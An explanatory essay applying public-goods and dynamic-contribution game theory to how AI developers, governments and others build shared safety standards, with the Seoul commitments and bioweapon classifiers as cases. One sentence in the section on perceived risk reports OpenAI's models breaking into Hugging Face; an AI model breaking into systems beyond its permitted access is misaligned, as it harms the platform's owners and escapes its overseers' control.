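# How Many Actors Can Build Shared AI Safety Standards Step by Step, and When They Succeed

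## Who contributes, to what, and why contributions fall short

Shared AI safety standards are requirements for AI developers that many parties build up together. No company or government controls enough of the field to make it safe alone, so each adds a piece. For example, one company publishes the danger level at which it would hold back a model, another lets auditors in, and a government institute shares a test. A contribution is anything a party does towards the common aim that requires some sacrifice, and the safety target is the level of protection the parties are trying to reach together. Economists have studied such joint efforts since the 1950s, using examples such as alliances, dykes and clean air, and people working on AI governance have borrowed much of their theory.

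Filters against biological weapons show the difficulty on a small scale. Since mid-2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run a separate program, called a classifier, on its stronger models to detect and block outputs that would help someone make a bioweapon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that this adds up to close to 5% of the total cost of running some models. For a developer that spends $1 billion a year running its models, that would be nearly $50 million.

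Anthropic alone pays for its classifiers, but they also protect its competitors and people who have never used Claude. Only some other companies run similar classifiers, and Amodei wrote that nothing requires a company to keep one. A company that drops its classifier saves money, and a would-be attacker refused by one company's model can try another's. Amodei fears a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company benefits from dropping its classifier even though all would be better off if they all kept theirs.

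Commercial pressure makes the temptation larger. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cited a Goldman Sachs estimate of more than $7 trillion in spending on AI over five years. To earn that back, the leading companies have to outpace each other and also keep customers from moving to open-weight models, which anyone can download and which can be cheaper to run. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, pointed out that the big American labs are issuing warnings while losing commercial ground to cheaper open-weight models from China. Those warnings may be self-interested, since rules that raise everyone's costs may suit the companies that already pay them. That would not change what the classifier costs, but it is a reason to ask who would gain commercially from any proposed standard.

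### The parties and what they can add

| Party | Possible contributions |
|---|---|
| Frontier developers: companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability | Tests before release, safeguards, protection of model weights against theft, access for auditors, delay |
| Open-weight developers, some of them also at the frontier | Tests and removal of dangerous material before publication; models that outside researchers can examine |
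| Governments | Laws, research money, risk thresholds agreed with other states |
| Safety institutes: state bodies that test AI models | Tests, technical staff, knowledge of security threats |
| Outside evaluators | Independent tests and reviews of developers' safety claims |
| Standards bodies | Written procedures that many companies can follow |
| Insurers | Premiums that reward precautions |
| Civil society | Public comparison of companies, scrutiny, pressure |

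Timing matters most for open-weight developers, who have to build in whatever protection they want before publication, because a classifier that runs on a company's own servers does not travel with a downloaded copy of the model. Outside evaluators need people to believe them, but Mills described a trust gap that arises because some evaluators have close ties to the industry and because investors and funders overlap across the research community. Insurers are limited by the size of the possible harm. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) noted in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that a disaster could exceed what any company or insurer could pay, and that a company whose losses are limited to its own assets has reason to give the worst cases too little weight.

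Civil society has little to contribute besides publicity. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, grades AI companies on their safety work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces its grades for summer 2025, when no company scored above a D for its plans against existential risk.

### From principle to law

The parties put their contributions into documents of very different force. The bioweapon case can illustrate all of them.

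- A principle states an aim: AI should not help anyone build a biological weapon. It gives an auditor nothing to measure.
- A commitment is a promise by a named party, for instance to test every new model for this ability before release.
- A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. The trigger is a capability threshold. When Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might be doubling or tripling an attacker's likelihood of success in some relevant areas, the company released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter protections that its framework prescribes.
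- A technical standard specifies how to build or run something, such as the controls around stored model weights.
- An assessment standard is an agreed procedure for measuring whether a model or developer meets a requirement: which tasks, how many attempts, what score counts as a pass.
- A law binds everyone in its territory, including companies that never agreed to it, and the state can punish a breach.

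A law binds companies that would never volunteer, but it comes late. Amodei, who supports legislation, complained in June 2026 that the US Congress can take several years to act, and that AI could go from a toy to an enormously powerful system in that time. Much of the interest in voluntary standards comes from this delay.

### Public goods and free riding

A public good is something that everyone can enjoy whether or not they contributed to it (non-excludability), and that one party's use does not diminish (non-rivalry). *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from Oxford and partner institutions, gives a stable climate and a low risk of world war as examples. Protection from an AI catastrophe also has both properties.

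Free riding means benefiting from others' contributions without contributing. Suppose a piece of safety research costs its developer 10 and brings a benefit of 4 to each of five developers, including the one that pays. The total benefit is 20, but the developer that pays gets back only 4 and ends up 6 worse off. If all five fund one such piece each, every developer receives 20 and spends 10, a net gain of 10. A developer that stops paying while the other four continue receives 16 and spends nothing, so it gains 16. All five have this reason to stop, and if they all do, nobody gains anything.

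Some contributions avoid this problem because the supplier can withhold them. Economists call something a club good if people can be excluded from it but one person's use leaves no less for others, as with an academic journal. de Neufville (2021), in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, observed that private and group interests are easier to reconcile for club goods, since the supplier can reserve them for those who have paid. For example, a group that shares reports of AI incidents only with companies that file their own has some leverage over its members, whereas someone who publishes a safety technique can't withhold it from readers who contribute nothing.

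### How efforts combine

People free ride far less in practice than the traditional theory predicts. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, offered one explanation, which is that the level of a public good does not always depend on the sum of individual contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, had already described two alternatives, in which the level depends on only the smallest contribution or only the largest. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates all three cases with a city under attack. The city's defence may depend on the combined labour of the wall's builders, on the lowest point of the wall, where the enemy can climb over, or on the highest of several walls.

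Contributions to safety research mostly add together. In Varian's model, a party that values success at *v* and pays *c* per unit of effort *x* receives *P(F)v − cx*, where *F* is the combined effort and *P(F)* is the chance that the system holds. It adds effort until the benefit it gets from the last unit equals the cost, or *vP′(F) = c*. The group would want effort to continue until the last unit's benefit to all parties combined equaled *c*. For example, suppose *P(F)* is 1 − e^(−F) and a disaster would cost each of five developers ten times as much as a unit of research. A developer that counts only its own losses stops contributing when the remaining chance of disaster is 10%. If it counted the losses of all five, it would continue until the chance was 2%. Varian also showed that when the parties differ, the one with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the rest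 free ride.

Containing a dangerous capability is closer to the weakest-link case, in which the lowest contribution sets everyone's protection, because an attacker needs only one model that will help. Grey and Segerie similarly argued that one company's strong security measures protect little if competitors deploy systems that bad actors can exploit. Suppose three developers would accept safeguards up to levels 8, 6 and 3, provided the others match them. The highest level they can settle on is 3, but they can also get stuck at 1 or at nothing, because no developer gains by raising its safeguards alone. AI does not fit this case perfectly, since a poorly guarded model does less damage if it is weak or hard to obtain, and Varian allowed that many systems mix the cases.

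The benefit from a discovery that everyone can copy, such as a reliable way of proving that a model will behave as intended, depends only on the best single effort. Suppose finding it costs 30 and it is worth 20 to each of five developers. Together they would gain 100, but no single developer will pay 30 to gain 20. If it is worth 40 to the largest developer, that company pays and the other four copy the result. Under this rule, smaller parallel attempts add nothing. In real research, however, nobody knows which approach will work, so a second attempt adds another chance of success.

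The same total effort therefore gives very different protection. Here three developers divide 12 units between them:

| Division of effort | Sum of efforts | Weakest effort | Best single effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| 6, 4, 2 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| 12, 0, 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

It hardly matters who does the extra research. A leader that goes from 6 to 10 on containment achieves nothing while the laggard stays at 2, and would do better to give the laggard its classifier. Spreading the money evenly is the worst plan in the table for producing a breakthrough.

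Theory predicts that free riding is rarest under the weakest-link rule, where a shirker also reduces its own protection, and most common under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments strongly confirmed this. But their subjects moved in sequence, and Varian showed that when one party can see what the other has done, the weakest-link game no longer has bad outcomes and the parties settle at the highest level both will accept. Developers who cannot observe each other's safeguards have no assurance of reaching that level. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) also note in *One bad apple spoils the barrel* that under the weakest-link rule, others cannot compensate for one subject's low contribution.

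### What makes developers cooperate

In an early account of the problem, Askell and colleagues, then all at OpenAI, argued that each of the usual incentives to make a product safe is weaker for AI companies. Customers cannot judge how risky a complex model is. Much of the harm would fall on people who neither buy nor use the model, so it would cost the developer little. Regulators would need detailed technical understanding, and companies can move abroad to avoid regulation. Drug companies also race to market, but regulation, liability and market forces have together raised the minimum level of safety they need to compete.

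Their model has two developers. Each may cooperate, which means keeping up an acceptable investment in safety while still competing on everything else, or defect. A developer receives *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects while the other cooperates, and *d* if both defect. If it puts the probability of the other's cooperation at *p*, cooperation pays when

*pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d*

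The five factors that favour cooperation are the five quantities in this line. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a shorter version for general readers, gives examples of several of them.

- High trust (a higher *p*): each company expects the others to reciprocate, for instance because they publish what they invest in safety.
- Shared upside (a higher *a*): mutual cooperation brings larger gains.
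- Low exposure (a higher *b*): a company loses little if it cooperates alone. Electronics makers that switched to lead-free solder had nothing to fear from a rival that did not, because EU rules kept the rival's products out of the market.
- Low advantage (a lower *c*): defection gains little. A maker of USB connectors that departs from the standard ends up with a plug that fits almost nothing.
- Shared downside (a lower *d*): mutual defection hurts everyone. After the Three Mile Island accident American nuclear operators set up and paid for an institute to inspect their own plants.

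For example, suppose *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 4 and *d* = 1. A company then does better by defecting even if it is certain that its rival will cooperate. If a fine lowers *c* to 2, cooperating is better when *p* exceeds one half. If a market rule also raises *b* to 0.5, the threshold falls to one third. Penalties and market rules can therefore reduce how much competitors need to trust each other to cooperate.

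Askell and colleagues acknowledged that the race to cut safety depends on at least a moderate advantage from being first, and that latecomers do better in many markets. They also noted that real companies cooperate by degrees and interact repeatedly, and that repeated interaction usually makes cooperation easier than a single round does. But closely matched companies have more to gain from defecting. The paper recommended four strategies: correcting false beliefs about rivals' interests, joint research, more openness to oversight, and rewards or penalties tied to safety standards. They thought openness worked especially well in small steps, because each step leaves less to gain by cheating.

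The Oxford analysis extends the discussion from companies to states and warns that calling safety a global public good may blur responsibility. If safety is everyone's job, the few companies and states that can do most about it have an excuse to do less. Blomquist and colleagues also describe a "safety-capability paradox". Better tools for seeing inside a model help its overseers but may also help build a stronger model, so a government may hoard a safety advance that it would otherwise share. Incident procedures and basic test protocols are easier to separate from capability, so they are more likely to be early contributions. Poorer countries may see safety requirements as an obstacle to their development, as some saw limits on emissions.

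They also argue, more hopefully, that a powerful state may gain so much from safety that it will provide some regardless of what others do, like the largest developer in the discovery example. Economists call such parties a privileged group. But Blomquist and colleagues add that great powers acting separately in this way could still feed a race between them.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to a common set of AI safety commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists nine companies from the United States (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), two from South Korea (Naver and Samsung Electronics), two from the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute), and one each from Canada (Cohere), France (Mistral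 AI) and China (Zhipu.ai). More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024).

Each signatory undertook to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France. The eight numbered paragraphs cover what the framework should contain and how the company should account for it:

- assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
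- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, explain how it chose them, and monitor how close its models come;
- explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds;
- set out what it will do if a model reaches one, and in the extreme not develop or deploy the model at all;
- keep investing in its ability to do these things;
- assign internal roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources;
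- report publicly on implementation, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit to society, and share more detail with trusted parties such as its home government;
- explain what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing its risks and its adherence to the framework.

The signatories also affirmed a list of current best practices, including internal and external red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), security for unreleased model weights, and rewards for outsiders who report vulnerabilities.

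Each company sets its own thresholds under this text. It should take input from trusted parties, including its home government where appropriate, but its thresholds need not match anyone else's, and the text provides no inspector or penalty. All sixteen companies could therefore keep their commitments and still stop at different levels of danger. Governments took up part of this problem at the same summit, where 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. In a statement quoted by Tech Monitor, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the companies' promises as an important step but said that they "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

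## When gradual contributions reach a common target

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments face no inspections or penalties. Parties in this position can still discipline each other to some extent by splitting a large contribution into small ones. *Giving Little by Little* (Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund, 2007) quotes a 1960 example from Thomas Schelling, in which two parties each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. If one pays the full sum first, the other may keep its money. If they pay in small instalments, neither ever has more than one instalment at risk, and each can stop as soon as the other does.

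Among AI developers, an instalment could be one more shared test or one more safeguard. Marx and Matthews (2000), in *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project*, worked out when such instalments can complete a joint project even though every party cares only about its own payoff. When the number of rounds is fixed, this depends on the completion benefit, the extra gain that arrives only when total contributions reach the target.

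### Three developers and a target of 12

In a simple form of the model, each party receives

*v* × (total contributed) − (its own contribution) + *b* if the total reaches the target

Here *v* is what a party gains from each unit that anyone contributes, and *b* is the completion benefit. When *v* is below 1, a party gains less from each unit it contributes than it gives up. Contributions beyond the target add nothing, and nobody can take a contribution back.

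Suppose three developers share a target of 12, with *v* = 0.5 and *b* = 1. If each gives 4, each ends up with 6 + 1 − 4 = 3. They would all end up with 0 if nobody gave anything, so all three would like the project to succeed.

The project fails if there is only one round of contributions. A developer that expects the other two to give 4 each would pay 4 and receive 3 (2 from its own contribution, plus the completion benefit of 1), so it keeps its money. Unequal shares don't help, because a developer will give at most *b*/(1 − *v*) = 2 in one round, and that much only if its gift completes the project. Three gifts of 2 make 6, half the target. The only equilibrium (an outcome in which no party could gain by changing its own choice alone) is that nobody gives anything.

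In a two-round version, each developer contributes 2.5 in the first round and 1.5 in the second. They all see the total after the first round, and if it is below 7.5, they all stop contributing.

- In round two, a developer that withholds its contribution saves 1.5. It forfeits the 0.75 which those units would have returned and the completion benefit of 1, or 1.75 in all.
- In round one, a developer that withholds saves 2.5. It forfeits the 1.25 that its contribution would have returned. It also loses round two, because the others stop. That round would have brought it 2.25 from everyone's contributions and 1 from completion, at a cost of 1.5, for a net gain of 1.75. It therefore forfeits 3.

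A developer does best by contributing in both rounds. It ends up with 3 if it follows the plan, 2.75 if it drops out in round two, and 2.5 if it withholds from the start. The others' threat to stop after a shortfall in round one is also credible, because more than 4.5 units would still be needed and a developer that expects nothing from the other two will not give more than 2.

Without the completion benefit, nobody contributes in either round. Withholding in round two saves 1.5 and forfeits only 0.75, whatever happened in round one. Everyone can foresee in round one that nobody will contribute in round two, so withholding in round one doesn't put any later contributions at risk. It saves 2.5 and forfeits 1.25. Adding more rounds doesn't change this result as long as everyone knows which round is the last.

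The completion benefit can be small because it only has to cover what a developer loses on its final contribution, which is 0.75 in this example. A reward of 0.75 to each developer, 2.25 in total, would secure contributions worth 12. If the developers instead gave 1 unit in each of four rounds, a reward of 0.5 each would be enough.

The developers can even do without it if there is no last round. Suppose each gives a third of its remaining share in every round, starting with 1.33, then 0.89, and so on. When each still has *R* to give, continuing brings each developer 1.5*R* in benefits in return for contributing *R*, a net gain of 0.5*R*. A developer that withholds gets only 0.33*R*, its benefit from the other two's current contributions, before everyone stops. Continuing is therefore better at every stage if the developers do not discount the future much. The total approaches 12 but never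 reaches it. *Achievable Outcomes of Dynamic Contribution Games* (Matthews, 2011) proved similar results for a wide class of games with no fixed end, and showed that the parties can get close to the goal in very little time if the rounds are short.

### The conditions

Marx and Matthews found that the parties can essentially complete a project if there are enough rounds, their preferences are similar, and they are patient or the rounds are short. The parties need to see the total after each round, but not how much each one contributed.

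More rounds make larger targets possible. With the same *v* and *b*, three developers can reach a target of at most 6 in one round, 18 in two and 42 in three. To reach 42, each would give 8, then 4, then 2. The largest step can come first because that is when a developer has the most future cooperation to lose. This is almost the opposite of the common advice to start small and build trust. But the calculation assumes that everyone expects the plan to work, and real parties have to find out whether it will. Duffy and colleagues cite an experiment by Andreoni and Samuelson, who split a prisoner's dilemma into two rounds and found that starting with the smaller stakes helped.

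Patience matters because a developer gives something up now in return for others' cooperation later. In the two-round example, contributing in round one lowers a developer's payoff by a net 1.25 and secures a gain of 1.75 in round two. If the developer values a gain in the next round at less than about 71% of the same gain now, it doesn't contribute and the plan fails. Shorter rounds help because developers discount the next round's gains less.

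Differences in preferences limit what the group can ask of each member. Suppose one of the three developers has a *v* of only 0.2. It will give at most 1.25 in the final round, so it refuses the 1.5 that the plan requires, and the others would have to make up the difference. Matthews showed that this has a limit too, because a plan fails if some parties could do better by contributing less among themselves, with nothing from the rest. A standard that leaves two large companies with most of the cost could fail in this way even if the whole group would gain from it.

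Making the total visible does not always help. Georgiadis and Powell (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Dynamic Provision of Public Goods*, cite a result that under certain assumptions a team works efficiently if its members never see progress until the project is complete. The models in those notes mostly exclude punishment for past behaviour, so a visible total does not help members enforce a plan. In the three-developer example, however, the developers need to see the total to know when to stop.

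### When each partner waits for the other

Admati and Perry (1991), in *Joint Projects without Commitment*, had earlier reached a more pessimistic conclusion. In their model, two partners take turns contributing to a project. They cannot recover their contributions, and they gain nothing until the project is complete. Each tries to leave as much as possible to the other, and some projects that would benefit both are never completed.

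For example, suppose a completed project is worth 10 to each of two developers, and both value gains one round later at 90% of gains now. When the project still needs *R* in contributions, the developer whose turn it is can finish it and gain 10 − *R*, or wait for its partner to finish it in the next round and gain the equivalent of 9. It finishes only if *R* is 1 or less. The option to wait also limits each earlier contribution, and all the contributions together can total at most 10. If both developers behave like this, a project that needs 15 in contributions never starts, although it is worth 20 to the pair.

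This result differs from Marx and Matthews's because of several assumptions, including the order of moves. When developers contribute at the same time, each can expect the others to give nothing after a shortfall, and that expectation can be self-fulfilling. When they take turns on an all-or-nothing project, a developer close to the end will finish out of self-interest, so a threat to walk away is not credible. The order of moves matters less if benefits grow smoothly with the total. Matthews found that in one class of such games, with short rounds, the parties can reach the same outcomes whether they move together or in turn.

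A deadline also changes the outcome. If the second developer has the last move, it cannot leave any of the work to its partner, so it will contribute up to 10 to a project worth 10. The first developer can then contribute slightly more than 5 and rely on the second for the rest. According to Tajika (2019), in *Contribute once! Full efficiency in a dynamic contribution game*, Marx and Matthews proved more generally that, with a finite deadline, sufficiently patient partners in the Admati and Perry setting always complete the project. A known last round therefore prevents cooperation when there is no completion benefit, but restores it when the whole benefit comes at completion.

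The deadlock may also depend on the partners being identical. *Collaboration Between and Within Groups* (Iaryczower, Oliveros and Parihar, 2022) reviews a version by Compte and Jehiel in which one partner values the project more than the other and so cannot credibly refuse to finish it. If both are very patient, they complete any worthwhile project, with one large contribution each. The paper then puts several members in each of two groups and rules out threats based on past behaviour. Members begin to wait for others in their own group, work alternates between the groups, and some worthwhile projects fail however patient everyone is. Two equal groups with slightly different valuations can still complete larger projects than a uniform team. Although similar preferences help when parties can enforce a plan by threatening to stop, without such threats it helps if one party values the result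 too much to wait for the others.

Admati and Perry offered a more direct remedy, in which partners make pledges and pay only once the pledges cover the whole cost. The outcome is efficient, and neither partner risks paying for half a project. A developer could likewise promise to adopt a costly safeguard once a stated number of competitors have promised the same. This is a conditional commitment, a promise whose force depends on what other parties do. It requires a way to enforce everyone's promises once the condition is met, which the developers in the three-party example did not need.

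Tajika found that letting each party contribute only once can also rule out the outcome in which nobody gives. In the earlier example of a project that costs 15, suppose the first developer contributes 6, leaving 9. Since the first cannot contribute again, the project fails unless the second contributes 9, which it does because the project is worth 10 to it. The first gains by starting, so doing nothing is no longer an equilibrium. The result requires at least as many rounds as parties and an all-or-nothing project. When benefits grow gradually, the restriction lowers total contributions. Tajika cites a fundraising experiment in which donors received a letter promising that if they gave once, the charity would never ask again. The letter doubled initial donations. Nobody could sensibly promise an AI developer that it will only have to adopt one safeguard, since the next model may need others.

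### What people did in the laboratory

Duffy and colleagues tested the theory with almost the same numbers as the three-developer example. They recruited 300 people from two universities in Pittsburgh and put them in anonymous groups of three. Each person had six chips, worth 10 cents each if kept. A chip in the group account paid 5 cents to every member, and a group that reached 12 chips received 70 cents per member, including a completion bonus of 10 cents. Some groups had one round to contribute and others had four, with the total announced after each round. Other groups played without the bonus, so 12 chips paid 60 cents per member. Everyone played 15 games, with new partners each time.

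In the four-round game with the bonus, one equilibrium is for each player to give one chip per round and stop after any shortfall. Each player then earns 90 cents. A player who stops in the first, second, third or fourth round earns 70, 75, 80 or 85 cents, respectively. The theory therefore predicts that groups may complete the project in this version and that nobody will give anything in the other three.

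The researchers also ran a fifth version, with four rounds and no bonus, in which players did not see the group's total until the game ended. The table gives the average number of chips in the group account, out of a possible 18.

| Version | All 15 games | First 5 games | Last 5 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round, bonus | 3.02 | 4.44 | 1.83 |
| Four rounds, bonus | 6.51 | 8.43 | 4.97 |
| One round, no bonus | 2.65 | 4.23 | 1.29 |
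| Four rounds, no bonus | 5.16 | 7.24 | 3.25 |
| Four rounds, no bonus, total hidden | 4.15 | 6.10 | 2.52 |

Splitting the contribution into steps roughly doubled the amount contributed, both with and without the bonus, and the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. This is hard to reconcile with Marx and Matthews's theory, in which players have no reason to contribute in four rounds if there is no bonus.

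The bonus raised the success rate in the four-round game. Over the four sessions of each version, 38 of 300 groups reached the target with the bonus, compared with 18 of 300 without it. In the one-round games, one group out of 600 did. But about seven in eight groups failed even under the conditions that the theory favours, and contributions fell as players gained experience, so players did not learn to reach the better equilibrium.

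The results also gave little support to Schelling's explanation. Players did respond to each other in the four-round game with the bonus, contributing 38% of the time when a partner had given something in the previous round and 14% of the time when neither had. But if contributions were higher mainly because players could test one another's good faith, hiding the total should have removed most of the increase. Instead, average contributions fell only from 5.16 to 4.15 chips, which was at most a marginally significant difference, and stayed well above the one-round level.

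Duffy and colleagues suspect that much of the increase came from having more occasions to give. About 10–15% of players gave something in any given round even when their partners had just given nothing. Some may have been trying to restart cooperation, and others may have given by mistake. Nobody can give less than zero, so mistakes by people who meant to give nothing could only raise the total, and four rounds allow more such mistakes than one.

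These percentages are weak evidence of how AI companies would behave. The players were strangers who could not talk and were playing for cents, while companies have lawyers and analysts to work out their incentives and can negotiate a plan with each other before they start. But the players knew the target, the value of every chip and the number of rounds, and companies know none of these precisely. The experiment supports asking for contributions in several steps, but gives much less support to the idea that a small prize at the end will get a group to its target.

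### How well AI safety fits the theory

Bioweapon classifiers are a natural candidate for a completion benefit in AI safety because they are a weakest-link case. When the last capable model gets one, everyone's protection jumps because attackers can no longer switch to an unprotected model. The same holds for protecting model weights from theft, if a thief needs only one poorly guarded company.

In this case most of the value comes at the end, so instalments are less necessary. Suppose that in the three-developer example contributions returned nothing along the way, and the completed project was worth 7 to each developer, as before. Each would be willing to give its share of 4 in a single round if it expected the other two to do the same. The difficulty, as in any weakest-link effort, is being sure that the others will contribute.

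Safety research adds up gradually, so someone would have to create the completion benefit. Duffy and colleagues give the example of public radio stations that promise to end their fundraising early if they reach the target. A government could similarly offer to accept one common test in place of several separate ones once all the major developers had adopted it. The arithmetic of the example is encouraging because the reward can be far smaller than the contributions it secures. But a government that can reward developers could also reward each one for its own contribution, and then no developer would have to rely on the others. A joint reward makes most sense when the benefit depends on everyone taking part, as with a test that is useful only if all companies accept its results.

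Either kind of benefit may be temporary. A new developer, or an open-weight model that catches up, can reopen a gap that the others had closed. The parties may also be unsure where the target lies, so nobody knows which contribution will reach it. They may also disagree about the target as work proceeds. Bowen, Georgiadis and Lambert (2019), in *Collective Choice in Dynamic Public Good Provision*, studied two partners who choose the size of a project together. As the project progresses, the more efficient partner wants a smaller project and the less efficient one wants a larger one. If the same happened with a safety standard, the company best able to meet it might be the first to say the work is finished.

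How others react to an early contribution also depends on whether the benefit arrives only when the project is complete or builds up continuously. Georgiadis and Powell explain that progress on all-or-nothing projects encourages further effort, because the reward is nearer and each remaining step is worth more. When benefits build up continuously, early contributions tend to reduce later ones, because others can enjoy what is already there. A company that publishes a lot of safety research may therefore lead its competitors to do less of their own, while one that closes a gap in containment may give the next company more reason to follow.

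In all the simple versions of the model with simultaneous moves, nobody contributing remains an equilibrium, and we cannot predict from theory which equilibrium the developers will reach. One argument for optimism is that they are not starting from zero, because a developer that values safety enough to fund part of it alone, as Anthropic does with its classifiers, reduces what the others must contribute. Conditional pledges can also help, because they let a cautious developer commit without the risk of being the only one. Neither helps much if the largest missing contribution must come from a company that thinks the danger is small.

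A more serious objection is that developers may not carry out the threat to stop. Suppose a developer in the two-round example gives 2 in the first round instead of the 2.5 it promised. If the other two carry out their threat, each of them ends up with 1. If they relent, and all three split the remaining 5 units equally, each of the two ends up with 2.83, so they do better by relenting. But a developer that expects this will give less from the start, because it finishes with 3.33, more than the 3 it would have earned by keeping its promise. In AI, the harm from carrying out the threat could be much greater than in the example. A company that abandoned its safety work because a competitor had cut corners would expose its own customers, and everybody else, to greater danger.

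There are two replies to this, and I would put more weight on the second.

In the model, an actor can stop contributing, but its past contributions stay in place. A company could likewise keep its classifier running while holding back the next step, such as a longer delay before release. That limits the damage, but the public still loses whatever the company holds back.

The better reply is that the others can respond less drastically. Suppose a developer gives 2.1 in the first round, and the others ask it to make up the missing 0.4 in the second. It must now give 1.9, which would return 0.95 plus the completion benefit of 1, for a total of 1.95, so it gives the full amount. The project succeeds, and the developer gains nothing by delaying. This works only if the shortfall is small, because no developer will give more than 2 in the last round, and only if the others know who fell short. They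 can also withhold club goods, such as shared incident reports, from that developer without reducing the public's protection.

Many AI safeguards also differ from the contributions in the model because their owners can withdraw them. Published tests are an exception, but a company can switch off a classifier overnight, and some developers have loosened earlier commitments because of what rivals were doing. An experiment by Kurzban and colleagues, which Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund (2005) describe in an earlier draft of *Giving Little by Little*, suggests the ability to withdraw matters. Participants had 90 seconds to contribute and saw the group's contributions in real time. They gave more when they could not take contributions back. When contributions were final, they also gave more if they saw the smallest contribution in the group than if they saw the largest. Showing the minimum may have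 made it harder to free ride on generous members.

Developers would find it harder than these participants did to see what others have contributed. Safety work has no common unit of measurement, and the Seoul text allows companies to keep some of it confidential. A company may therefore miss a competitor's shortfall, or suspect one that never happened and stop contributing.

The number of rounds is uncertain too. Developers keep releasing new models, so they have many occasions to respond to each other and no fixed last round. That favours cooperation even without a completion benefit. But a developer that expects its next model to give it a decisive lead may see that release as the last round that matters, and so have little to lose if the others stop cooperating afterwards.

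## How group size, cost and uncertainty affect the outcome

In a group of three, each developer can see that the project will fail without its help. But sixteen companies initially signed the Seoul commitments, and any one of them might reasonably think its own effort makes little difference. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) models this problem to find out when people will follow the many published sets of principles for AI research. It cites a survey that found at least 84 such documents.

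### A model of who follows the norms

Each member of a group starts with an endowment of 1 and either contributes, by following the norm, or does not. The outcome depends on five quantities:

- *N*, the number of members in the group;
- *c*, the share of its endowment that a contributor gives up;
- *p*\*, the participation threshold, or the share of members who must contribute for the effort to succeed;
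- *r*, the perceived risk that failure will lead to harm;
- *m*, the share of its endowment that every member expects to lose in that case.

A contributor's payoff is

1 − *c* − *rm*(1 − *S*)

where *S* is 1 if enough members contribute and 0 if they do not. A non-contributor receives the same amount plus *c*.

| | Enough members contribute | Too few contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor | 1 − *c* | 1 − *rm* − *c* |
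| Non-contributor | 1 | 1 − *rm* |

Within any one group, those who do not contribute always do better than those who do. Contributing can spread only if contributors are in successful groups more often than non-contributors.

It spreads by imitation, so nobody has to work out the best strategy. LaCroix and Mohseni simulated a population of 100, sorted at random into groups of up to 20. At each step, one member compares the average payoff of its strategy with that of another randomly chosen member, and copies the other with probability

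1 / (1 + *e*^(5 × (own payoff − other's payoff)))

Members have a 62% chance of copying a strategy that earns 0.1 more than their own and a 38% chance of copying one that earns 0.1 less. They also occasionally change strategy at random.

Contributing did best in the simulations when groups were small, the cost was low and the perceived risk was high, but a low cost did not guarantee success. For many combinations of these conditions, the population ended up with almost nobody contributing. For others, a mixture of contributors and free riders could also last, though the population did not always reach it, and a high participation threshold made it harder to reach. Combinations in which everyone tended to contribute were rare.

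Risk and loss affect the outcome only through their product, *rm*. A 10% chance of losing everything has the same effect as the certain loss of a tenth. Because *r* and *m* are perceived values, an alarming event can change behaviour even if the real danger stays the same. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also quoted Altman as saying that it was the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". LaCroix and Mohseni suggest that overstating the consequences of failure may do less harm than understating them. Overstatement is risky for AI companies because some critics already see their warnings as self-interested.

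### When one contribution makes the difference

Suppose contributing costs a tenth of the endowment (*c* = 0.1), failure brings an expected loss of half the endowment (*rm* = 0.5), and six in ten members must contribute (*p*\* = 0.6). A developer's contribution changes the outcome only if the group is exactly one contributor short.

In a group of ten, this happens when exactly five of the other nine contribute. If each does so independently with probability *x*, the chance is 126*x*⁵(1 − *x*)⁴, which is at most about 0.26. The expected gain from contributing is therefore at most 0.26 × 0.5 = 0.13. This is more than the cost of 0.1, so contributing can be worthwhile. In a group of 20, exactly 11 of the other 19 must contribute, and the chance of that is at most about 0.18. The expected gain is then at most 0.09, which is less than the cost, so contributing is never worthwhile.

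| Group size | Contributors needed | Highest chance of making the difference | Highest expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 12 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

Making the group four times larger roughly halves the gain. A lower contribution cost or a greater fear of failure could offset this. At a cost of 0.05, contributing could also be worthwhile in the group of 20. A developer in the group of ten that put *rm* at 0.2 instead of 0.5 would gain at most 0.05, so it would not contribute at a cost of 0.1.

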